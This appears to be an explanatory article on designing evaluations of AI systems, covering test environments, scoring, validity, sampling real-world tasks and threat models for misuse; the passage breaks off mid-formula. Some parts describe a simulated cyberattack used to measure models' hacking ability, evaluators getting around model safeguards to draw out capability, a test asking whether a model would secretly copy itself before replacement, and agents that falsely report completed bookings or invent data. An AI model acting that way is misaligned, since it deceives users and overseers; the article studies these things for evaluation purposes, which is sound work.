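# Designing test environments and scenarios for evaluating what AI systems can do

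## What a capability test consists of

An evaluation is a planned test of an AI system, meant to support a stated claim about it. An airline that wants a language model to handle booking changes runs one to learn how often it will get a change right. A government institute may test the same model to learn whether it could help a criminal break into a company's computers. The two tests have the same parts but different purposes, and much of the difficulty in designing either comes from that difference. The airline needs to know how the system usually performs, while the institute needs to know what a capable and determined person could get it to do.

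In 2023 most tests of language models still worked like a written exam. The evaluator sent a question, the model returned an answer, and a program or a person marked it. Since then developers have turned models into agents by connecting them to tools such as web browsers and command lines and letting them take many steps on their own. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the best models in late 2023 completed fewer than 5% of the institute's software tasks that take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40%. Tests have expanded too. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes five levels: single questions, open-ended chat, two kinds of agent benchmark (a benchmark is a standard set of tasks), and small sets of long real-world tasks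 where people read the logs closely.

An agent test has more parts that can break than an exam question does. It needs files, programs, accounts and sometimes a simulated customer, and any of these can fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability. Kapoor and colleagues mention agents that could do a task but ran into a CAPTCHA or a limit on the number of requests. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, attribute the problem to the complex set-up of agent tests and to their unstructured results, such as edited code, which are hard to check. One of their cases is OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. Changes to live websites since its release had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome browser section, so the benchmark understated one agent's performance there by 28 percentage points.

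### One run, from task to score

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test for customer-service agents, and its airline half shows what each part of an evaluation does. The test environment is everything the system interacts with during the test. Here it consists of an invented database with 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations; thirteen tools for reading or changing that database; and a simulated customer. A second language model plays the customer, with private instructions that set out who it is, what it wants and what it would settle for. The agent receives a written policy on baggage, refunds and changes.

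Suppose the customer wants to change a flight on a basic economy ticket. The opening message goes to the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. The scaffold combines the message with the policy and a description of the tools, and passes the text to the model. The model can only return text. If it returns a message, the scaffold forwards it to the customer. If it returns a tool call, such as a request for the reservation details, the scaffold runs the call against the database and adds the result to the model's next input. After a few rounds, the model finds that the ticket is basic economy, which the policy does not allow customers to change, and offers to cancel and rebook instead. The run ends when the customer model produces a stop signal. The transcript is the full record of messages, actions and tool outputs.

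The scorer is the procedure that turns what the system did into a result. In τ-bench it is a short program with two checks. It compares the final database with the single end state that the policy and the customer's wishes allow, and it searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed, such as a price. Each check yields 0 or 1 and the program multiplies them, so a run succeeds only if it passes both. The database check matters because, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, an agent can finish with the words "Your flight has been booked" when no reservation exists. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that this check can miss policy violations, since an agent that acts without first getting the customer's confirmation can still pass.

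One run is weak evidence of what a language model can do, because the model generates its words partly at random and may solve a task once and fail it the next time. Evaluators therefore repeat each task and average the results. Running each of the 50 airline tasks four times produces 200 results, and 120 successes give a score of 60%. That score could come from an agent that always solves 30 of the tasks and never the other 20, or from one that solves every task about 60% of the time, and the difference would matter to an airline.

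An agent on a simulated company network goes through the same cycle at much greater length. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* uses a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated computer network for practising and scoring attack or defence. The agent's task is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. This takes 32 steps, which include exploring the network, exploiting weaknesses, stealing credentials and moving from one machine to the next. UK AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the agent runs in a standard scaffold with the security tools of Kali Linux and a budget of up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The scaffold condenses the record when it grows too long. The steps are grouped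 into nine milestones, which the scorer uses to give partial credit.

Partial credit matters in a task this long. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 of the 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best in that comparison, averaged 16. A scorer that counted only complete attacks would have given Opus 4.6 the same score as a model that never got past the first machine.

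### What the score is a score of

Both examples test a model together with its scaffold, and the scaffold can make a large difference. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems, UK AISI found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds from outside developers raised average success by almost 40% over the strongest model in a minimal scaffold. The gap later narrowed, for reasons the institute could not separate. This poses little difficulty for the airline, which will deploy one particular combination of model, scaffold and policy and should test that combination. The institute's task is harder because an attacker who can get at the model can put it in whatever scaffold works best, and a result from one scaffold may be a poor guide to performance in another.

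A score may also reflect capability, propensity or the strength of the defences, and evaluators need to distinguish these. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) defines a capability roughly as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, barring unfavourable conditions. A propensity is a tendency to behave in some way. A model may be able to explain how to develop a bioweapon but have no propensity to do so. The airline's agent may be able to apply the refund rules but still tend to waive them for customers who complain.

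Propensities also affect ordinary results. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) compared systems with similar capability profiles and found that differences in traits such as risk aversion predictably changed how well they did on tasks. Propensities need a different kind of scale from capabilities, because more ability never hurts performance on a task, whereas an agent can be either too cautious or too rash. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) therefore gives each test item both a lower and an upper bound.

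Safeguards are measures a developer uses to try to stop users from extracting harmful help. Evaluators can measure their strength directly by how much work it takes to get past them. UK AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain malicious requests, the second model's safeguards took 40 times as much expert effort to break. It also found weaknesses in every system it tested. A safeguard test does not measure the capability behind the safeguard, and evaluators learn little about capability from a test in which the model keeps refusing.

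### Four ways a result can mislead

An evaluation's construct is the ability or behaviour it sets out to measure, and its construct validity is the degree to which it measures that construct. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think many safety tests have low construct validity. These tests describe a situation in a paragraph and have the model pick a response. For example, a test might tell the model that it will be replaced tomorrow and could secretly copy itself, then ask whether it would. An agent inside a company would learn of its replacement from one email among lunch plans, policy documents and file listings. It would have tools for taking action and no list of answers to choose from. A reassuring answer to the paragraph is therefore weak evidence of how the agent would behave. How weak is an open empirical question, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge.

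A task is valid if the systems that can solve it are exactly those with the ability being tested. The τ-bench airline tasks did not meet this condition. In 38% of them, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the correct outcome is an unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues pointed out that an agent that returns nothing passes all of these. It scores 38% without any knowledge of airline rules, while an agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, scored about 35%.

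A test has outcome validity when its scorer reports success if and only if the system did the task. SWE-bench Verified, a vetted subset of SWE-bench, scores an agent's repair by running software tests, which can miss errors. Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis in which agents passed 5.2% of the benchmark's tasks with incorrect repairs. Scorers can also reject successful work. Anthropic reports that on a booking task in τ-bench's successor, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, and the scorer marked it as a failure.

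A test can meet all these criteria and still lack external validity, meaning that its results do not hold outside the test. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, took 18 of τ-bench's online-shopping tasks, kept the agent and the scorer, and replaced the simulated customer with real people. With American participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at tasks it had never solved with the simulated customer, and in 39.0% of attempts at tasks it had solved 60% of the time in simulation. The simulation therefore underestimated the agent's success on the first group of tasks and overestimated it on the second, so no single correction would fix both errors. The agent ran on GPT-4o, so the numbers are dated. The participants were also following assigned instructions, so the test still differed from serving customers with real complaints about their own orders.

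### Typical and maximum performance

The same set of runs can look poor or alarming depending on the purpose of the test. Yao and colleagues distinguish two statistics. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds; the second, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. If a system has solved a task c times in n runs, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

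pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Mythos Preview completed the network attack in 3 runs out of 10. For three attempts, pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or about 71%, and pass^3 is 1/120, or under 1%. An airline could do nothing with an agent that handled three customers in a row correctly less than once in a hundred times. An attacker who can afford to fail needs only one success.

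How much help the system should get during the test also depends on the test's purpose. The airline's test should stay close to ordinary conditions, with the prompts, budget and customers that the deployed agent will have. Extra help that the agent won't get in service makes the score too high. In tests for misuse, evaluators try to draw out the most the model can do, and UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the target as the "ceiling" that a well-motivated actor could reach. That ceiling depends on the actor. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) accepts limited effort to draw out capabilities if the attacker is unsophisticated, but requires a much more thorough search if the attacker is an expert. UK AISI likewise suggests that tests for misuse by novices should use the kind of prompts a novice would write.

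A success is therefore easier to interpret than a failure. A single genuine success shows that the ability exists, even if someone had to help. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store for about $1,000, with one avoidable human intervention. This shows that an agent can do the task, but, as they note of such demonstrations in general, it is little evidence of how a typical attempt would go. A failure may only mean that the evaluators did not find the right prompt or scaffold. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls it a commonplace that tests give only a lower bound on capability.

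The division is not exact, because an airline also has to care about its worst cases. One customer who discovers how to talk the agent into free flights will tell others. But the division settles many practical questions, such as how to treat refusals. If the airline's agent refuses a legitimate request, the score should count that as a failure, because customers will get the same refusal. A model's refusal to attack the simulated network tells the evaluator something about its safeguards, but the evaluator has to find a way around them before the run can count as evidence of what the model can do.

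## Turning an intended use or a feared harm into a measurable objective

It is safer to start from the decision that the result will inform than to pick a benchmark and then ask what its score means, which is likely to lead to a claim that the score cannot support. The evaluator first works out what would have to be true for the decision to be right. This is the claim, and the ability or behaviour it is about is the construct. An operational definition then states what a system must observably do, and under what conditions, to count as having that ability or behaviour, and a metric turns those observations into a number. Finally, the evaluator names the value at which the decision would change. If no score would change the decision, the test is unnecessary for that purpose.

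*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, observes that evaluators often start with what to measure and never clearly state why, which can bias the whole process. NIST, the US standards agency, takes the same view in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for organisations to build tests from their own objectives.

### Users, tasks and the price of an error

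The airline first has to decide whether it would let the agent change bookings on its own or only draft changes for staff to approve. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone.

Suppose an airline wants an AI system to handle customer requests alone. The construct should then come from the airline's records, which show who writes in, what they ask for and how often. The test should use the same policy, tools, scaffold and spending limit as the planned service. Each of these choices narrows the claim. For example, a test that uses only English chat messages supports no conclusion about phone calls in Spanish, and the written objective should include that limit.

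The obvious metric, accuracy, is the share of requests that the agent handles correctly, so it treats all errors alike even when some cost far more than others. In an invented example, a request costs the airline $6 when staff handle it and $1 when the agent does. Wrongly refusing a customer costs $20 on average in repeat calls and lost business, while wrongly granting a change or refund costs $150. Staff wrongly refuse 3% of requests and wrongly grant 1%, so their errors cost 0.03 × $20 + 0.01 × $150 = $2.10 per request. The agent saves $5 in handling, so it is worth using if its errors cost less than $5 + $2.10 = $7.10 per request.

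Suppose agent A wrongly refuses 10% of requests and wrongly grants 2%, at a cost of $5.00 per request, while agent B wrongly refuses 4% and wrongly grants 8%, at a cost of $12.80. Both have an accuracy of 88%, but only agent A is worth deploying. Wrongful grants, the more expensive error, are also common. When the Princeton researchers checked transcripts from τ-bench against a list of rules, incorrect charges and refunds were the most frequent violation across the models they tested.

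An average cost can still be low when a rare failure is disastrous. The Princeton researchers note that engineers of safety-critical systems may prefer frequent harmless failures to a single catastrophic one. The airline therefore needs a separate limit for errors it considers unacceptable at any measurable rate, such as changing the booking of a customer who is not in the conversation.

### The step that now stops an attacker

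For a feared harm, the evaluator starts with a threat model, which describes who could cause the harm, by what steps, and where AI could help. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the resources an attacker needs to the rungs of a ladder. Every attacker already has some rungs, such as money, expertise or equipment, and AI can supply some of the missing ones. A capability becomes dangerous when it makes an obstacle on a credible path to harm materially easier to overcome. A novice who learns about uranium enrichment from a model still lacks centrifuges and fissile material, and a propagandist who uses a model to write still needs an audience that trusts the author.

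The evaluator lists the steps of the attack, marks the ones that currently stop the attacker, and tests the AI system on those. Suppose a small criminal group wants to steal a mid-sized company's data and demand money for it. The group can buy a stolen password and knows how to collect a ransom, but none of its members can find their way through an unfamiliar network. It lacks skilled labour, and The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated network, tests whether an AI system can supply it. For a group that already employs skilled intruders, a score on that test would matter less, and the evaluator might instead measure how many companies the group could attack at once.

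CSIS also recommends recording any change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise; the human help still needed and the physical obstacles that remain; and whether the same capability would strengthen the defence. The defensive benefit affects the release decision more than the measurement. A model that finds weaknesses for attackers can also find them for the company's own staff, which may be a reason to restrict who gets access rather than withhold the model.

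A threshold for this test can come from what the group can afford. Suppose it can attack ten companies, with the same independent chance of success, p, each time. The chance that at least one attack succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^10

and this reaches one half when p is about 6.7%. A model that completes one attack in fifteen would already give the group an even chance of getting what it wants. Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts are well above that line. Ten failures would not show that a model was below it, however, because a model exactly on the line would fail all ten attempts half the time. It would take 44 failures in a row to bring that chance under 5%.

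The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption about the group. A richer group could attack a hundred companies, which would lower the threshold to about 0.7%. A written threat model at least exposes that assumption to people who know more about criminals than the evaluator does.

### Marginal risk and absolute ability

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what an attacker could already do by other means. CSIS puts marginal risk at the centre of dangerous-capability testing and likens its approach to that of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). Measuring it requires a comparison, because otherwise a model that repeats what any textbook contains could look dangerous. If people use the model, one group works with it and another works with ordinary tools such as a search engine. If an agent works alone, the evaluator also runs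 existing attack software and older models on the same network.

Marginal risk depends on the baseline, though, and the baseline changes as new models are released. Suppose successive models complete an attack in 5%, 12%, 19%, 26% and 33% of attempts, and each developer compares its model with the previous one. If developers act only on an increase of 10 percentage points, none of them acts, because each release adds 7, even though the success rate rises by 28 points overall. Developers can also count each other's models as part of the baseline, so each concludes that its own model adds little risk.

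This is a good reason to also report absolute ability, meaning the success rate before the baseline is subtracted. Readers who dispute the baseline can then substitute their own, and results from different years remain comparable if the test stays the same. The absolute figure can't replace the comparison, since it includes help that was already available without the model. For the network attack, a sensible rule is to set the threshold on the absolute rate, with an exception where freely available models already do as well.

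With these choices made, both objectives fit in a short table. The dollar figures and the criminal group's resources are the invented ones from above.

| | Booking agent | Attack on a company network |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to let the agent change bookings without staff approval | Whether to advise the developer to restrict access before release |
| Claim | For chat requests in English, the agent costs less than staff, errors included | The model would let a criminal group with no skilled intruder steal a mid-sized company's data |
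| Construct | Handling booking requests correctly under the airline's policy | Working through an unfamiliar network to reach protected data |
| Operational definition | The final database is the one the policy allows, and the customer confirmed any change beforehand | The agent completes all 32 steps within 100 million tokens and without human hints |
| Metric | Average cost of errors per request, and the number of runs that alter another customer's booking | Share of attempts that complete the attack, for this model and for the best freely available one |
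| Result that changes the decision | Keep staff approval at $7.10 or more, or if any run alters another customer's booking | Advise restriction at 6.7% or more, unless freely available models do as well |

### Why developers' thresholds are hard to test

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires further safeguards. Developers usually describe these thresholds in terms of harm. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reached the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gave novices meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, that enabled them to create known threats. A model reached the same level in cybersecurity if it removed bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 had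 a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

These thresholds name an attacker and an outcome, and OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline prevents the drift described above. But words such as "meaningful", "significantly" and "reasonably" are open to interpretation. Imagine a trial in which 2 of 100 novices complete a task without the model and 6 of 100 complete it with the model. The model has tripled the success rate, but 94 of the novices using it still fail. Two careful readers could disagree about whether that help is meaningful, and the policy gives no success rate, time limit or number of novices that would decide it. Evaluators also cannot ethically test the final outcome, so they measure earlier steps and argue about how much those steps show.

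The wording is loose partly because a threshold tied to one benchmark score would become useless once every model passed the benchmark, and a developer could satisfy it by tuning the model to the test. A developer can keep the general wording and still publish, before testing, which results on which tests would place a model below the threshold. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models goes some way towards this. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign still choose the risk tiers they use to decide whether a risk is acceptable, but they must describe and justify those tiers, along with the safeguards each would require.

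### How often benchmark designers define what they measure

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) examined how well published benchmarks handle these steps. The review began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search left 2,189. A language model then removed articles that were clearly off-topic, and 29 experts read the remaining 522 and kept 445. For each benchmark, the experts recorded what it claimed to measure, its tasks and metric, and how its designers supported their claims.

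Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure. Almost half of the definitions covered concepts whose meaning is contested, such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. About a third compared the results with a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

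Some of these figures rest on judgement. When two experts coded the same 46 articles, their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review gives a fair picture of academic benchmarks up to 2024, but it left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and predates most of today's agent tests. The record of government institutes and developers could be better or worse.

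Bean and colleagues recommend that designers define the phenomenon, measure only that, choose representative tasks, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for models that have seen the questions in training, use statistics to compare models, analyse errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. Measuring only the phenomenon is hard because almost every task needs other skills too. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a structured format, which a model can get wrong even when it knows the answer. Bean and colleagues suggest testing such skills separately or allowing retries. A formatting error that would also stop the airline's deployed agent is a real failure, but in the network attack test it may hide an ability that an attacker could recover by changing a few lines of the scaffold.

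Bean and colleagues apply the recommendations to GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems. GSM8K's designers said they wanted to test informal reasoning, and they recognised that arithmetic errors could obscure it, so they gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would have the benchmark itself handle the arithmetic, so that every model faces the same conditions. They judge GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics. Citing a high score as evidence of logical reasoning in general is a problem, because the problems also require reading comprehension and nobody has measured how much each skill contributes.

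Kearns (2025) tries to quantify this relation between scores and abilities in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Psychologists face a similar problem with personality tests. They use latent factor models, which explain correlations in people's answers to many questions by a few hidden traits. On language models, the main "ability" this method extracts tends to be largely a stand-in for the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), because larger models do better on almost everything. Computer scientists instead predict performance from scaling laws, which describe how models improve regularly with size, but this method doesn't account for measurement error.

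Kearns combines the latent factor model with the scaling-law method. In his model, a language model's size influences a set of hidden capabilities, which produce its benchmark scores, with some error. He fitted this model to results from a public leaderboard. It explained the scores more simply than the latent factor model and removed the factor that stood in for size. It also predicted scores on tasks it had not been fitted to more accurately than the scaling-law method.

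This is useful evidence about what a family of benchmarks has in common, but it can't correct a badly chosen objective, because a factor that links many reasoning tests may still have little to do with rebooking a flight. The method also needs results from many models on many tests, which an airline comparing two agents on 50 tasks doesn't have.

### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance has begun to include the steps that benchmark designers skip. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) announced a draft of NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. No final version appears to have followed. Under the draft, according to Smith (2026) in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, evaluators should document the intended use of the results and the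 construct, and state whether each benchmark measures the construct directly or is only a proxy. The Princeton researchers want the draft to go further and treat reliability as a separate objective, because their tests of 14 models showed accuracy rising steadily while reliability barely improved.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. The guidance builds on the NIST draft and adopts parts of Bean and colleagues' checklist almost word for word. It asks for a precise operational definition, a statement of what the construct leaves out, and separate measurement of its components where possible. It also warns that automatic scoring can lead evaluators to favour whatever a machine can easily mark. The guidance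 does not cover agent tests, attempts to break safeguards or studies of uplift. Its advice on objectives applies to both running examples, the airline and the institute, but they will need other guidance for much of the rest.

The EU's requirements have more force. The Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to comply with legal duties under the EU's AI Act. The chairs who drafted its safety chapter expected those duties to fall on about 5 to 15 companies. Appendix 3 of that chapter, as the network summarises it, requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result reflects what the evaluator set out to test rather than a flaw in the set-up. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) had proposed these three criteria for EU evaluations, along with portability.

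Appendix 3 also ties the test to the threat model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the effort to draw out a model's abilities must match both the capabilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use. Lighter tests that companies run during development need not meet the appendix's standards. NIST and the network give more practical help with writing down a construct, while the Code focuses on whether the evidence is good enough to support a decision about risk.

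### Fixing the plan before the results arrive

A written objective is of little use if the evaluator can revise it after seeing the scores. For example, an evaluator could summarize Mythos Preview's ten network attacks by reporting that the model completed 30% of its attempts, that it got through 69% of the steps on average, or that it had a 71% chance of at least one success in three tries. All of these figures are correct, but a developer who wanted to reassure the public would prefer the first, and one selling a security product might prefer the last.

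Pre-registration removes much of this freedom. Before collecting data, the evaluator deposits a time-stamped document that sets out the question, the methods and the planned analysis. Medicine and psychology adopted the practice because researchers were withholding unwelcome results or trying different analyses until one gave the answer they wanted. Carro and colleagues see similar incentives in AI. In the recent model reports they examined, leading developers give little information about why they chose particular benchmarks or whether they ran others and left them out.

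The PREP-Eval protocol has six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis, and conclusions. The evaluator registers the plan at the end of the third phase, before the full test begins. The registration can stay private or go to a trusted outside body, which is important when the test's details might help an attacker. If pilot runs then reveal a broken tool or an ambiguous task, the evaluator may change the plan but must record the change. The final report explains every departure from the registered version. If the institute registers the share of complete attacks as its main metric, it can still report the average number of steps, and readers will know which figure it had committed to.

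Carro and colleagues apply the protocol to six cases, five of them existing studies fitted to it afterwards and one hypothetical. These cases show that the format works for different kinds of evaluation, but not that it makes evaluations more accurate. An evaluator could also secretly run the test before registering the plan. Public registration with outside feedback makes this riskier, because a reviewer may ask for a change that can't be made once the test has been run.

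## Choosing tasks that represent real use

An evaluator can test only a small share of the tasks that the claim covers. The full set of those tasks is called the population. For the airline, the population is every chat request in English that the booking agent will receive over the next year. Those requests don't exist yet, so the airline has to sample from the closest record it has, probably last year's chats, and correct for any known differences.

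Many benchmark designers skip this step. Bean and colleagues found that 27.0% of the benchmarks in their review relied on convenience sampling, taking whatever examples were at hand. Only 17.1% used random sampling or stratified sampling, in which the designer divides the population into groups and draws from each. Convenience sampling can bias a test in ways that are easy to overlook. For example, the AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A benchmark that reuses AIME questions is therefore a poor guide to how well a model calculates with awkward numbers.

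Random sampling has its own problem, which is that it finds few of the rare cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of the airline's requests are simple changes and questions, 9.8% are refunds and 0.2% concern children travelling alone. A random sample of 500 would contain one request about a child on average, and 37% of such samples would contain none. The airline could instead draw 200 simple requests, 200 refunds and 100 requests about children. If the agent fails 4%, 10% and 30% of these respectively, it fails 58 of the 500, or 11.6%. This overstates the failure rate of the service as a whole, because the sample has far too many hard cases. To correct it, the airline multiplies each group's failure rate by the group's share of real requests:

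0.90 × 4% + 0.098 × 10% + 0.002 × 30% ≈ 4.6%

The airline can account for costs the same way. If a failure costs $20 on a simple request, $100 on a refund and $5,000 on a request about a child, failures cost $4.70 per request on average. Requests about children account for $3.00 of that, although they make up one request in 500.

The government institute has no such record because the model has not been released. It uses the threat model to define its population as the company networks that the criminal group might plausibly attack. One simulated network is a sample of one from that population, and experts have to judge how typical it is.

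### Where tasks come from

Records of real use preserve how people word their requests, what they leave out and how often they ask for each thing. *ShellBench* (2026) builds its tasks from real requests that people made to AI agents in their personal lives. The Remote Labor Index uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, think using these projects makes the index more realistic than benchmarks whose tasks experts made up. According to the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard when the index launched and 15.8% eight months later.

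Real tasks can still be an unrepresentative sample. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects whose results a person can judge by looking or listening, so it has a lot of animation and product design and little of the other work people do remotely. Logs also record what people asked of an older system. If the airline's customers learned that its previous chatbot couldn't handle group bookings, they may have stopped asking, and last year's chats would contain few such requests even if the new agent will receive many. Material removed from logs for privacy often includes the messy personal details that make a request hard.

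Logs of AI use also can't cover work that people have not yet handed to AI. To cover that work, evaluators can start from a description of the economy. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations and their tasks, to check what existing tests cover. They had a language model match examples from 43 agent benchmarks to O*NET's categories, and human annotators agreed with about 90% of the matches they checked. Most of the examples fell under computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of American workers. Management accounted for 1.4% of the examples and legal work for 0.3%, although 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. Wang and colleagues suggest that designers favour work that is easy to describe in a prompt and easy to check.

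*GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark, bases its choice of tasks on the US economy (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It starts with the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP. From these it selects the 44 occupations that pay the most in total wages within their sector and in which at least 60% of the work, weighted by each task's importance and frequency, is digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work, and matched them to O*NET's task list to find gaps in coverage. Each of the 1,320 tasks went through at least three human reviews.

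This procedure makes the choice of occupations easy to defend, but the tasks are simpler than the actual work. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, private data, proprietary software or talking to other people. They also put all the necessary context into the prompt, and found that models did worse when given less. Finley, Panavas and colleagues (2026) tried to restore this difficulty in *DAYJOB*, whose 130 healthcare and finance tasks start from a brief request. The agent has to work out which documents matter and whether the request rests on a false premise. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model they tested, passed about 24% of attempts in each field, while the best model on GDPval in February 2026 matched or beat the human expert 74% of the time. This gap does not measure the effect of brief requests, because DAYJOB fails any attempt that misses one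 of around 50 criteria.

Experts also tend to write tasks they expect to be difficult. APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal work, used language models to make its tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham could not tell how far this moved the tasks from ordinary work. Even choosing which population of tasks to sample involves a judgement about what matters. *JobBench* (2026) selects tasks that workers say they would like to delegate, while GDPval selects tasks by economic value, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other without either result being wrong.

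Covering many occupations does not make a set of tasks representative. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) introduces GDPWorks, a set of 83 tasks that adds 36 occupations to GDPval's 44, but warns that it is not a GDP-weighted sample. A test named after an occupation can also cover very little of the job. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of compiling a table from several reports, which could be the last step of an analysis or a check during an audit. It recommends that designers report the activity a task represents, the conditions under which the agent does it, what the agent must hand over to the next person, and which part of that is scored. If someone has already selected the relevant documents, for instance, the test does not measure whether the agent can find them.

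A program or a language model can generate synthetic tasks, sometimes along with the organisation they belong to. This is cheaper than paying experts and avoids the privacy problems of logs. *OfficeTown* (2026) contains 406 tasks from 23 simulated organisations, with requests from people holding 139 different job titles. Bean and colleagues found synthetic examples in 47.5% of the benchmarks they reviewed, and warn that generating more examples can carry forward the bias of an unrepresentative sample. The generator determines the mix of tasks, so an evaluator can't learn from 10,000 invented booking requests how often customers ask for refunds. Synthetic tasks are more useful for adding examples to a group that the evaluator has already found to be rare, such as the requests about children. The airline would still need its real records to set that group's weight.

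Finally, evaluators can give an agent real work outside any simulation. Kapoor and colleagues call this an open-world evaluation, the last of their five levels of testing. The work would typically take a person days or weeks and often involves live services. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. In their iPhone app experiment, the main difficulty was meant to be the work around the programming, most of which programming benchmarks leave out: code-signing certificates, a privacy policy, Apple's forms and the wait for review.

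The agent needed about 45 minutes to build and submit the app, and Apple approved it ten days later. The one avoidable intervention was to help the agent find credentials it had already received. Four others were due to Apple's rules or a software crash. Kapoor and colleagues learned from the logs that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's review form instead of asking for one. The finished app also had a sound switch that did nothing. Scoring the agent only on Apple's approval would have missed both problems.

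The experiment covered only one app, so it gives no success rate. Kapoor and colleagues accept that open-world evaluations can't reliably rank agents either, since two runs of the same agent may differ more than two agents do. But these evaluations can reveal problems that nobody had written a task for, and so can ordinary use inside a company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some employees access to a model trained for long tasks. They saw failures that the pre-release tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures.

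### Replaying conversations with an unreleased model

A developer with millions of recent conversations can use them to pick test questions and also to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's five-step method for making these forecasts, called deployment simulation.

1. **Sample.** The evaluator picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, Y. Each conversation is kept up to that message, which gives a prefix, and everything after it is deleted.
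2. **Regenerate.** The unreleased model, X, writes the next reply to each prefix.
3. **Audit.** An automated search looks through the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the developer's list.
4. **Estimate.** The evaluator fixes a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, and another model uses it to label every new reply.
5. **Check.** If the developer releases X, the same graders label a sample of its real replies, and the evaluator compares the two results.

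For a category of misbehaviour c, the predicted rate is

r_c(X → Y) = regenerated replies labelled c / all regenerated replies

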